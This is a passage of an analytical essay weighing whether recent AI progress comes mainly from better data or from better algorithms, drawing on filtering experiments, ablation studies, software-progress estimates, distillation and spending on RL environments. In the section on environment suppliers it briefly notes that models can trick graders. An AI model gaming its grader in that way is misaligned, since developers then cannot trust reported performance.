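Measurement problems may also explain part of the discrepancy. Very small models score close to guessing on many multiple-choice tests, which flattens the lower end of a curve and makes horizontal distances unreliable. Patel and Han repeated some runs with different random seeds, but each cell of the grid comes from a single seed, so a small difference between neighbouring years could be chance. They also did little tuning. A badly chosen learning rate can make a good recipe look poor, so the measured recipe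 gain could be too high or too low.

### What a budget of 10^19 FLOP can't show

The largest budget in the experiment was 10^19 FLOP, and GPT-3 took about 30,000 times as much (3 × 10^23 FLOP). At the usual 20 tokens per weight, 10^19 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million weights on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText can supply that many tokens without repeating a page, so the experiment measures almost none of the benefit of the newer collections' larger size. That size is one of the main reasons developers could train bigger models, so the experiment probably understates the contribution of data in this respect.

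The experiment probably understates the contribution of recipes too. Patel and Han argue that recipe research was valuable mainly because it made large amounts of compute usable. As models grow, gradients (the signals that adjust the weights) can explode or vanish, and memory runs out. Much work on architecture and optimisers went into preventing these problems, which rarely affect a model of 290 million weights. A change that keeps a very large training run from failing might therefore show no gain in a small one.

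Patel and Han also suspect that careful selection matters most to small models, because bad text uses up their limited capacity. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Developers also train models on up to 100 times the tokens that would be optimal if only training compute mattered, to keep the models small and cheap to run. A strict filter doesn't leave enough text for that.

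### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment most often cited on the other side, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on released models, that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a 3.6-million-weight version of the modern transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Then they undid one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

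Most of the effects were small. A newer activation function (the rule that sets how strongly each unit responds) gave a 1.17-fold gain, and a newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain. The AdamW optimiser gave a 1.67-fold gain over plain gradient descent, and learning-rate schedules made less than a 5% difference.

The combined effects were smaller than the separate results predicted. Multiplying the separate results for four changes made after 2017 predicts a gain of 3.55 times, but when Gundlach and colleagues undid all four at once, they measured a gain of only 1.33 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than in the Model T because the parts around it don't fit. Undoing one change in a modern system therefore measures this misfit as well as the change's own value. For all the changes between the older LSTM architecture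 and the modern transformer, the separate results predicted a gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. That shortfall is proportionally nearly as large as the one between 44 and 15 in Patel and Han's results. If Patel and Han varied one factor at a time around the newest pair, their shortfall may have a similar cause.

#### The extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues account for most of the gap between a gain of 7.9 and one of 22,000 by arguing that some improvements are worth more at larger scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million weights, and found that loss above the achievable minimum falls with compute C as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for transformers. With these exponents, the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 1.9 for each tenfold increase in compute, so extrapolating over a 100,000-fold increase multiplies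 the advantage by about 25.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the compute of leading models in 2023, taken as 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, switching from LSTMs to transformers made training 352 times more efficient. The other improvement that grows with scale is rebalancing model size against data. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers in 2020 to spend most of any extra compute on more weights, but the Chinchilla formula later showed that weights and tokens should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction improved efficiency by 3.7 times at the 2023 scale. All the remaining changes contribute another factor of 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, the two large changes account for 88% of that gain.

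The result depends heavily on the exponents of the two curves. Epoch AI has criticised the length of the extrapolation, since the measured LSTM runs stop below 10^17 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction. If the curves keep their measured values at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860 times. If they don't, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million times. The transition to transformers and the rebalancing remain the largest part of the total in these variations, so that finding is less sensitive to the exponents than the estimate of 3,360 times.

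#### Why people cite it against the data claim

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets. They trained every model on the same public collection, C4, and scored it by its loss on more text from C4, so a better collection could not have shown up as a gain. Dividing 22,000 by 3,360 leaves a factor of 6.5 for data, improved tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and all the changes nobody tested. That factor may understate what data contributes, because the 22,000 comes from a measure of how well models predict text. Such a measure may have missed much of what better data does for a model's ability to answer questions or write programs.

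The paper and the Patel and Han experiment also cover different periods. The switch to transformers came before GPT-2, so its 352-fold gain could not appear in a comparison that starts in 2019. Almost none of the gain from rebalancing could appear either, because Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a gain of only about 1% at 10^19 FLOP, compared with 3.7-fold at the 2023 scale. It is therefore quite possible that most of the gain came from data in small models after 2019, and from architecture in large models between 2012 and 2023.

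One comment on the work, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, which its author says Claude mostly wrote, objects that Gundlach and colleagues tested six of more than forty innovations. A co-author replied that many of those innovations, such as newer optimisers and reinforcement learning, fall outside the period they studied. The comment also notes that Gopher, a DeepMind model family from 2021, matched two open families from 2023 on HellaSwag with roughly a tenth of their compute, and it identifies no obvious difference in recipe that would explain this. One reply noted that Gopher's training set had about 20 times as much text from books, which could explain the gap. Better tuning at DeepMind could also explain it, and nobody can separate the two explanations without retraining the models.

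In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who relies partly on Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that recipe gains since 2018 are less than tenfold, which is consistent with the 3.7-fold gain Patel and Han measured. He checks his view against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests using $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He splits the roughly 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. He chose these factors to be plausible and to multiply to the right total, so they are more an illustration of his view than evidence for it.

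### Changing only the data

Several groups have kept the recipe fixed and compared collections using more compute than Patel and Han had. They followed the design of DataComp-LM, a large comparison from 2024. Gundlach and colleagues report that DataComp-LM claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for its own selection, DCLM-Baseline, while most earlier web collections were within a factor of three of each other at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. DataComp-LM had tested different examples of good text for the classifier behind DCLM-Baseline and kept the ones that raised benchmark scores.

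*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from a group mostly at Apple, makes that process explicit. The researchers took practice questions from ten benchmarks and ranked 10 million web documents by how similar each was to its closest question. They trained a classifier to predict the ranking for the rest of the web pool and kept the top tenth of the tokens. To keep the tests fair, they removed documents that overlapped with the test questions. Across more than 500 training runs at 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, matching the results from the selected data took 2.1 times as much compute with DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 times as much with the original pool.

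Models whose data matched the ten benchmarks did best on those benchmarks but were weaker at other things. When the researchers aimed the selection at 39 different benchmarks instead, the models' scores on the original ten still matched or beat those of models trained on the earlier collections, so some of the benefit carried over. Both results fit the claim that models do best on tasks that resemble their training data. They also suggest that Patel and Han's figure of 12.0 may partly reflect text that resembles the tests, because UltraFineWeb's builders chose text for its effect on model performance. The gain might be smaller on skills that nobody was measuring in 2025.

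#### Filters at larger scale

The same runs support Patel and Han's suspicion that larger models need less filtering. Keeping the top 3% of the pool worked best at 10^20 FLOP, and extrapolation suggests that keeping the top 30% would work best at 10^23.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether filtering stops helping altogether. They drew 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of them. Then they trained models on the unfiltered text and on each filtered version, repeating the text for as long as this improved the result. Models with 15 million weights seemed as if they would never do as well on the unfiltered text as on most of the filtered versions, however long they trained. Models with 330 million weights or more did better on the unfiltered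 text than on any of the filtered versions after enough training.

They also deliberately added junk to the training data. Documents made of random letter strings did little lasting harm to the larger models. Web pages with their words scrambled helped, apparently because a model can still learn which words occur together. In a model of 330 million weights, adding scrambled pages eventually gave a lower loss than training on the original sample alone, except in the most extreme mixture, which hadn't yet caught up when training stopped.

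This setting puts filtering at a disadvantage because the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, and a large model has to train on them thousands of times. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and a looser filter. From the trend, they predicted that unfiltered text from a 240-trillion-token web crawl would start to give better results than filtered text at about 10^30 FLOP. Greenblatt estimates that Anthropic's Mythos took a little over a thousand times the compute of GPT-3, which would be somewhat more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP. By these estimates, filtering a crawl of that size will remain worthwhile until training runs use more than a thousand times as much compute as Mythos.

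Well before that point, strict filtering leaves too little text. DCLM-Baseline has about 3.8 trillion tokens, so a model that trains on 32 trillion, as DeepSeek's V4 did, would have to go over it more than eight times. Earlier research reviewed in *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) found that up to about four passes are as good as new text, and that further passes help less. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that one pass over unfiltered text beats repeated passes over strictly filtered text, and that medium filtering with some repetition is probably better than either. Repetition does more harm in mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek's, which use only part of their weights for each token.

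In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam and Chen (2025) added measured amounts of noise to clean text. They extended the Chinchilla formula with a term for data quality and found that the effective amount of data falls more slowly than quality does, so moderate damage to a dataset has a relatively small effect. The size of the effect may be different for real web pages, where spam and repetition are harder to control than random noise.

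The gains from data selection therefore probably shrink as models grow, while Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest recipe gains grew with scale. Both trends make the ratio of 3.24 too high for frontier models, if "data" means filtered web text. How much too high is unclear, because nobody has tested every combination of old and new data with old and new recipes near frontier scale. At 10^22 FLOP, a thousand times Patel and Han's largest budget, selection still improved models as much as using several times more compute would, so its effect persists well beyond the range they tested.

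### Synthetic text

Developers now use synthetic data widely in pretraining. If they can get more good text by rewriting existing pages and generating new ones, they can filter strictly without having to train repeatedly on the same pages.

Some evidence suggests that rewriting training text helps. According to the comment on Gundlach and colleagues, the builders of Kimi K2, a large Chinese open model, had a language model rephrase texts on mathematics and general knowledge, which worked better than repeating the originals. Unless the rewriting model adds facts, a rephrased page contains none that the original lacked, so its advantage must come from the varied wording. A model trained on several wordings of the same fact is less likely to memorise any one of them.

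Distillation can save far more, and Epoch AI considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's case. Its example is DistilBERT, an early small model that kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. That is a gain of more than thirty times if one excludes the compute used to train BERT, as a developer who already has BERT fairly can. For the field as a whole, the gain depends on compute and data already used to train the teacher, and researchers can't learn from it how to build a better teacher.

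Synthetic data is therefore hard to credit to data, methods or compute alone, because the text is training data, the procedure for producing it is a method, and the model that writes it took compute to train. A cleaner test would keep the recipe and training budget fixed, start from one limited collection, and compare three ways of filling the rest of the budget: repeating the collection, having a model of the same strength rewrite it, and adding new human text. How close the results from rewriting came to those from new human text, relative to repetition, would show how well synthetic text can replace new human text. If the rewriting model were stronger than the one being trained, the result would also include the effect of distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's output.

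### Whether filtering counts as data

Greenblatt objects to the word "data". He discussed the experiment with Patel before it was finished, and distinguished three possible reasons why pretraining collections have improved since 2019. Companies might have paid more experts to write text, the web itself might have become a richer source, or researchers might have learned to crawl and filter it better. He thinks nearly all of the improvement came from better crawling and filtering. He said the step from OpenWebText to FineWeb, a later filtered crawl, "is better described as an algorithmic improvement", because researchers can study it with some GPUs and no expert data.

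The way people build data collections supports his view. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the open project Marin prepared the data for its latest large training run. The team started with 152 existing public datasets, removed duplicates and leaked benchmark answers, and sorted the remaining documents into 200 groups by topic and quality. Then it trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of these groups and fitted a formula that predicts benchmark scores from the mixture. The team collected no new text from experts and instead ran experiments, much as a team tuning an optimiser does.

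Like other small-scale research, these experiments can also give results that don't hold at full size. Suppose a valuable collection of text has 10 billion tokens and makes up a tenth of the training mixture. A trial run on 10 billion tokens uses a tenth of the collection once, whereas a full run on 10 trillion goes through all of it 100 times. *Repetition Mismatch* argues that this difference makes a mixture chosen in small trials unreliable at full size. Choosing a good mixture takes research skill as well as access to text.

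If Greenblatt is right, almost all of the 12.0 should be credited to research rather than data. Patel and Han's arithmetic would still be correct, but it would no longer show that progress depends on obtaining new data. Applying a 2025 filter to a 2019 crawl could probably have produced a large part of the gain. AI systems that can run experiments could also search for better filters without waiting for experts, and Patel and Han accept that automation might speed up this kind of progress a great deal.

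The case for crediting data is that the filter only finds text people have already written. Millidge complains in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the label "algorithmic" is misleading about what drove the gains. Greenblatt's rule also makes the data category too narrow. If whatever researchers can improve with GPUs alone is an algorithm, then most synthetic data and many machine-built RL environments are algorithms too, and no experiment on existing web text could ever count in favour of data. Calling every graded attempt in RL "data" has the opposite problem, because it makes the category too broad.

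Greenblatt's division is more useful for assessing the claim about real-world data because it separates better selection from new records. Applying UltraFineWeb's filter to a 2019 crawl would measure how much of the 12.0 depended on text written since then. Greenblatt suggested a similar test for later stages of training, comparing a team that has today's methods and very few human experts with one that has 2024 methods and a great many experts. He expects the team with today's methods to do quite well.

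## Estimates from released models and from what AI companies spend

The controlled experiments use models far smaller than current ones and leave out post-training, so researchers also study released models. They collect public test scores, estimate how much compute was used to train each model, and calculate how much less compute is needed each year to reach a given score. They call this reduction "software progress", and it covers everything that improves a model apart from more training compute.

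### Fitting scores against compute and date

Single benchmarks are a poor basis for this, because models often go from failing a benchmark to nearly perfect scores within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, and that the score is 50% when the two are equal. Because the models took overlapping sets of benchmarks, the method can compare two models that never took the same one.

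They then relate capability S to training compute F:

S = k·ln F + b

Here k is the return on extra compute, and b stands for everything else. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with exp(Δb/k) times less compute.

Estimating k requires models that differ in little besides compute. Ho and colleagues had enough data for three generations of Meta's Llama, with four models in each, and got an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the saving is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year. This result is very sensitive to k: Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a saving of 4 times, while Llama 3.1 alone gives 0.12 and 20 times. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs.

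A simpler method is to pick a capability level and plot the least compute needed to reach it by each date. This leaves only a handful of points per line. GPT-5 roughly matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million.

Anson Ho gathered the main estimates for Epoch AI, a research group, in February 2026. They include estimates from a 2024 paper that Ho wrote with Besiroglu and others, and from later work by Scher and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

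| Estimate | Compute saving per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1–50× (across Llama families) |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
| Ho's best guess, February 2026 | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The 2024 paper, the source of the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain, covers only pretraining. The other three studies mostly measure pretraining too, because developers publish little about the compute they use afterwards. Ho's guess is meant to include post-training.

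Ho finds it somewhat reassuring that different approaches all give a saving of several times a year. But the approaches aren't very independent, because Ho contributed to three of the five and all five rely on public data about released models. They can also share an error. One of Ho's papers assumed that every company has equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false, and Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

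The estimates are also hard to reconcile with the small-scale experiments. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and a gain of 10 times a year would compound to a factor of a million over six years. Patel and Han measured a joint gain from data and recipe of about 15 over a similar period. Even 2 times a year, the bottom of Ho's interval, would give 64. So either the estimates are much too high, or most of the progress came from things the experiments left out. These could include post-training, synthetic text, distillation, and recipe changes that help only at large scale. Some of the apparent progress may also come from developers tuning their models to the benchmarks.

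### Why the remainder can't separate data from algorithms

The term b rises when a developer finds a better optimiser or better training text. One could write b as the sum of a data term and a recipe term, but the fit constrains only the sum. Release dates don't help separate the two, since data and recipes both improve over time. A researcher would need a measure of data quality for each model, and most developers publish too little about their data to construct one.

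Data's contribution is also hard to separate from that of compute. Compute rises with the number of tokens, so the fit attributes the effect of extra text to compute. Replacing half the tokens with better ones leaves compute unchanged, so the fit attributes that improvement to software. A developer who collects a large new body of good text usually adds some tokens and replaces others.

Ho and co-authors once tried to split the remainder and found that most of it came from data efficiency rather than parameter efficiency. Data efficiency here means needing fewer tokens to reach a given performance. Either a better learning algorithm or better text would produce that, so the finding doesn't specifically support the data claim. Small changes to the fitting procedure also sometimes reversed the split, which Ho calls "pretty weak evidence".

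So the remainder is a total that any account of past progress has to explain. The case for data has to come from elsewhere.

### A year of progress with little extra compute

Ho's own argument for data starts from the observation that capability rose in 2025 although training compute grew little. The clearest case is GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes the lower compute to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model.

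Ho and colleagues give GPT-4.5 a capability score of 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, a score of 2.65. With their average k, a developer who relied on compute alone would have needed exp(0.56/0.168), or about 28 times as much training compute, to close that gap. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which is good evidence that something else drove progress that year. Ho thinks better data explains the progress more easily than recipe changes whose benefits grow with scale, because those need a larger training run to show their value.

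But a third explanation, which fits at least as well, is that GPT-5 at that setting reasons at length before it answers, while GPT-4.5 does not. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Training one takes both RL environments, which are data in Patel's sense, and a method for making RL work on long chains of reasoning. The model then uses extra compute on every answer, which the estimates of training compute leave out. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models were worth roughly a tenfold gain in compute efficiency on two tests of mathematics and science. Nobody has estimated how much of that gain came from the environments and how much from the method.

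### Copying a model's skill

Distillation gives more direct evidence, because it can change a student model's data without changing its architecture. DeepSeek distilled R1, its first widely used reasoning model, into several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho reports that the student with 7 billion weights scored 92.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 97.3% for R1. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it scored 49.1% against 71.5%. Ho calculates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given MATH score by multiple orders of magnitude, but only severalfold for a given GPQA score.

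About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this, roughly 1/8,000 of the 32 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain V4. This fits the idea that a few well-chosen records can teach a skill to a model that already has the prerequisites.

Ho guesses that the savings are smaller across a broad range of tasks, at several-fold. Small students lose more of the teacher's ability, and the smallest Qwen2.5 student, with 1.5 billion weights, scored only 33.8% on GPQA. Distilled models also tend to be worse at recalling facts.

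These results show that text alone can transfer a skill from one model to another. They don't show that the skill originally came from data, because the quality of R1's outputs depended on the large-scale RL that DeepSeek had already run. Distillation also can't account for all the measured software progress, because Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their dataset and still got their central estimate of 6 times a year.

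### What the lag of open models can show

In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel uses the same fact to argue more broadly that most of the progress does not come from settings, training tricks or small changes to the architecture. A rival can copy data through distillation, but not these, so if they drove most of the progress, catching up would be harder than it is. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months, a figure he takes from Epoch.

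The size of the lag depends on which models are compared. Patel's estimate of four months dates from June 2026. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that the gap is about three to six months, also citing Epoch. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, which include many of the best open ones, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. All of these figures compare released models, so the real lag is greater if the leading companies hold back their best systems for longer than their rivals do.

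The estimates above allow a rough check of whether a lag of this size is surprising. With k at 0.168, a tenfold increase in training compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39, units of capability. The frontier advances by about 0.55 units a year, so a company with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same software would trail by about eight months (six to ten, using the k of each Llama family). Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, although the gap in compute for individual training runs may be smaller.

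So a lag of four to seven months suggests that the followers' software is about as good as the leaders', at least as benchmarks measure it. Patel is right that whatever makes software better spreads fast. The difficulty is his premise that only data can spread this way, because methods spread quickly too:

- Companies publish them. DeepSeek described both its memory-saving form of attention and GRPO, the RL algorithm that many others now use.
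- Outsiders reconstruct them. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, from limited public information.
- Researchers change employers and take what they know with them, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral.
- Knowing that something works is itself useful. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies produced their own within months. Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1.

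The reasoning models are the hardest for Patel to explain. Ho cites researcher Nathan Lambert's point that reasoning ability typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning, so copied answers alone are unlikely to explain how rivals caught up.

Chinese companies can also smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud. Ho weakly guesses that the overall compute gap has stayed about the same, which would explain why the capability gap has too. Another explanation, from Longpre, is that much progress now comes after a model is released, through further RL and fine-tuning or by giving the model more time to answer.

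Distillation still matters. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times what it takes to distil R1. American companies want Washington to regulate the practice, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026). They have a commercial interest in restricting rivals, but they would probably not seek regulation if distillation didn't help those rivals. Of the routes that Ho considers, distillation is the most likely to help companies with little compute more than those with a lot, but Ho doubts that it makes up for a tenfold gap in compute.

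A better test would be whether the lag depends on public access to the models. If followers catch up mainly through distillation, they should do so slowly while a company keeps a model private and quickly once it opens the model to the public. If they rely mainly on published methods and staff, public access should make little difference.

### What developers buy

AI developers' spending on data is also evidence of its value. Barber and Denain (Epoch, January 2026) interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build RL environments. A single task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though a few complex software tasks reach $20,000. A replica of a simple website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee put a good copy of a product like Slack at about $300,000. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. Exclusive access to an environment costs four to five times as much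 as non-exclusive access.

The first tasks were in mathematics and code, and office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, is now a major area of growth. The suppliers' main difficulty is making more tasks without lowering their quality. One founder said that managing experts and checking their work is harder than finding them. A grader that a model can trick is worse than no grader, and building a reliable one takes many rounds of testing.

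The companies that sell this material have grown large. Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Patel puts the whole industry at billions of dollars a year. Suppliers of experts and builders of environments are also merging. Mercor bought the environment maker Deeptune in July (Riley 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

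#### The Mechanize deal

Patel's preferred example is the price Google discussed paying for Mechanize, a startup that builds environments for training models to code. PYMNTS's *Google Eyes $1.5 Billion Mechanize Deal to Enhance AI Coding* reports that investors had valued the company at $500 million in April 2026. By August, Google was in talks to pay more than $1.5 billion, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*. Patel, who is an investor in Mechanize (SiliconANGLE, 2026), rounded this up to nearly $2 billion and called it a market rate for "really good human expert data".

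Google completed a deal in September to hire staff from Mechanize rather than buy the company, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese article that relays Business Insider. Co-founder Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on the 2024 estimate of software progress, joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than ten engineers reportedly moved too. Mechanize is expected to continue under a new chief executive. The $1.5 billion figure comes from the talks, and the article gives no final price.

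The terms under discussion make this weak evidence for the value of expert data. Google wanted to hire some of the staff and take a non-exclusive licence to the technology, so its rivals could still have bought the same environments. The price was $1.5 billion for a company of about 35 people, so most of the money was probably for engineers who know how to build good environments. That fits Greenblatt's view better than Patel's. Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers know better which ones to make and use a great deal of AI labour to make them. He thought hiring many more experts mattered much less.

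### What a spending share measures

Greenblatt's other reply was that developers spend far more on compute than on data, perhaps 10 or 20 times as much, though he said he didn't know exactly. Barber and Denain cite figures that give a similar ratio. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over a year, and OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. Anthropic was the smaller company, so its own ratio of compute to data spending was presumably lower.

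Patel answered that oil is only 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. Greenblatt accepted this but said it undercuts Patel's own argument, because if spending doesn't reflect importance, Patel can't cite the price of Mechanize as proof that data matters.

They are partly answering different questions, and a simple model makes this clear. Suppose that progress depends on compute C and purchased data D as

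progress = C^a · D^d

A company that divides its budget optimally will then spend on compute and data in the ratio a to d. If that ratio is 20 to 1, four times as much data has the same effect as 7% more compute, since 4^(1/20) is about 1.07. At 10 to 1, it has the same effect as 15% more compute. This agrees with Greenblatt's claim that removing the last two doublings of expert data would not make a huge difference. But if D falls to zero in the same formula, so does progress, which is Patel's point. He also said that it would have been very difficult to make GPT-3.5 better at coding without human experts. Both can be right, because Greenblatt's claim is about the latest additions of data and Patel's is about having any data at all.

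The formula assumes that compute can substitute for data fairly smoothly, which may not be true of RL. Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task it trains on, usually more than the task costs to buy. (Mechanize sells tasks, so it benefits if buyers think that cheap ones waste compute.) At that rate, $1 billion of tasks priced between $200 and $2,000 would require between $1.2 billion and $12 billion of compute. If compute and tasks have to grow together, losing three quarters of the tasks would leave most of that compute without a productive use. The harm would depend on whether AI systems can write good replacement tasks. Greenblatt thinks they are already pretty good at it, but neither he nor Patel offers a measurement.

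The ratio also depends on what counts as data. Web text costs little to collect, and users supply records of their work by using a model. Some developers have their own staff build environments, and that spending wouldn't show up in the revenues of outside suppliers. When a developer runs a model to write synthetic text or make thousands of attempts at a task, the spending is counted as compute. If RL attempts are data, as Patel says, then a good part of the spending on compute is spending on data, and the ratio of 20 to 1 is a poor measure of how much compute and data each contribute.

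Changes in the price of tasks over time would be more informative than total spending. Patel thinks developers spend less on data than on compute partly because data is harder to scale up, and one founder told Barber and Denain that the difficulty of making enough good tasks was the constraint on revenue. If good tasks are the bottleneck, developers should be bidding up the price of a task of a given quality, but if AI systems can write good tasks, that price should be falling.

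## Measurements of rare knowledge and rare skills

To find out whether a model is bad at something because its training data contained little of it, researchers estimate how often a fact or skill appears in the data and compare that with how well models do on it. Totals for compute and spending can't answer this question. Researchers have made these comparisons most thoroughly for facts, because documents that mention a fact are fairly easy to count.

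### Facts and pictures

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the city where the poet was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered about 25% of questions with ten such documents and over 55% of questions with 10,000. Its accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents.

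Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who answered a similar set of questions with the background text in front of them did best on the ones with the fewest documents. Kandpal and colleagues also removed the documents matching a sample of questions from a training set, then trained a new model with 4.8 billion weights on the rest. On questions that had originally had many matching documents, it did much worse than a model trained on the full set. Both models mostly failed the questions that had originally had few. This experiment is much better evidence than the correlation, because the questions stayed the same and only the training changed.

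*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu et al., 2024) found a similar relation for 4,029 visual concepts in 34 models that recognise or generate images. Performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency in the training data, so going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 helped about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. Common concepts might also have more training images that closely resemble the test images, which could explain the result. To check this, the researchers removed the 50 million most similar images from a set of 200 million and trained again, and frequency still predicted performance.

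### Newer models

Outsiders can't repeat Kandpal's count on a frontier model because developers don't release the training data. Recent studies instead use substitutes, such as how popular a subject is or how often it appears in a public collection. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models using frequency in a public collection, so it describes its results on frequency as associations.

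*Beyond Questions* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 still recalls more about popular subjects than obscure ones. The paper grouped subjects by the number of statements about them in Wikidata, a public database. GPT-5.4's recall was 24% for the least popular group, 29% for the middle group and 39% for the most popular. Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored between 6% and 8% in all three groups, so popularity doesn't help every model. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that models prefer popular answers in multiple-choice tests. Larger models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family were more accurate, but their preference for popular answers was no weaker. The bias was weaker in reasoning models but still present.

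The most extensive test of whether newer models have improved at rare facts is by Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, who put up to 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity to 201 models. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%, but frontier models got only about 22–28% on the most obscure tier. For 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li fitted

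accuracy = b₀ + b₁·log₁₀(number of weights) + b₂·(months since January 2024)

A tenfold increase in the number of weights added about 15 percentage points. Each additional month in a model's release date added 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If that estimate is right, a year of progress had about the same effect as 27% more weights. On ordinary benchmarks, by contrast, earlier research found that the number of weights needed for a given score halves about every three and a half months, which is more than a tenfold drop in a year.

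Open developers changed their data and training recipes a great deal in that period, but those changes seem to have done little to improve knowledge of rare facts at a given model size. Li assigned questions to tiers according to which of six models could answer them, so the tiers are partly circular and exaggerate how neatly larger models reach the more obscure ones. This should matter less when comparing older and newer models of the same size. Refusals also lower the scores of some recent models, including several versions of Claude Opus.

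A fact can be in the training data and still not be learned. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, which developers of open models routinely include in pretraining. Each model answered each question eight times, and a fact counted as unknown if fewer than a quarter of the answers were right. Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and the language of the question. Even among the tenth of facts from the most-viewed articles, the unknown share was at least 58% for each model. When Google's Gemma 4 12B reasoned before answering, the share of facts it reliably answered correctly in Arabic rose only from 6.5% to 9.0%.

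Different companies' models also failed on mostly the same facts, but a large overlap is expected when each model fails on most of the questions. The facts they knew overlapped 5 to 12 times as much as chance would predict. Shared training text would explain this. Kandpal and colleagues had found that five public text collections rank facts by frequency in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

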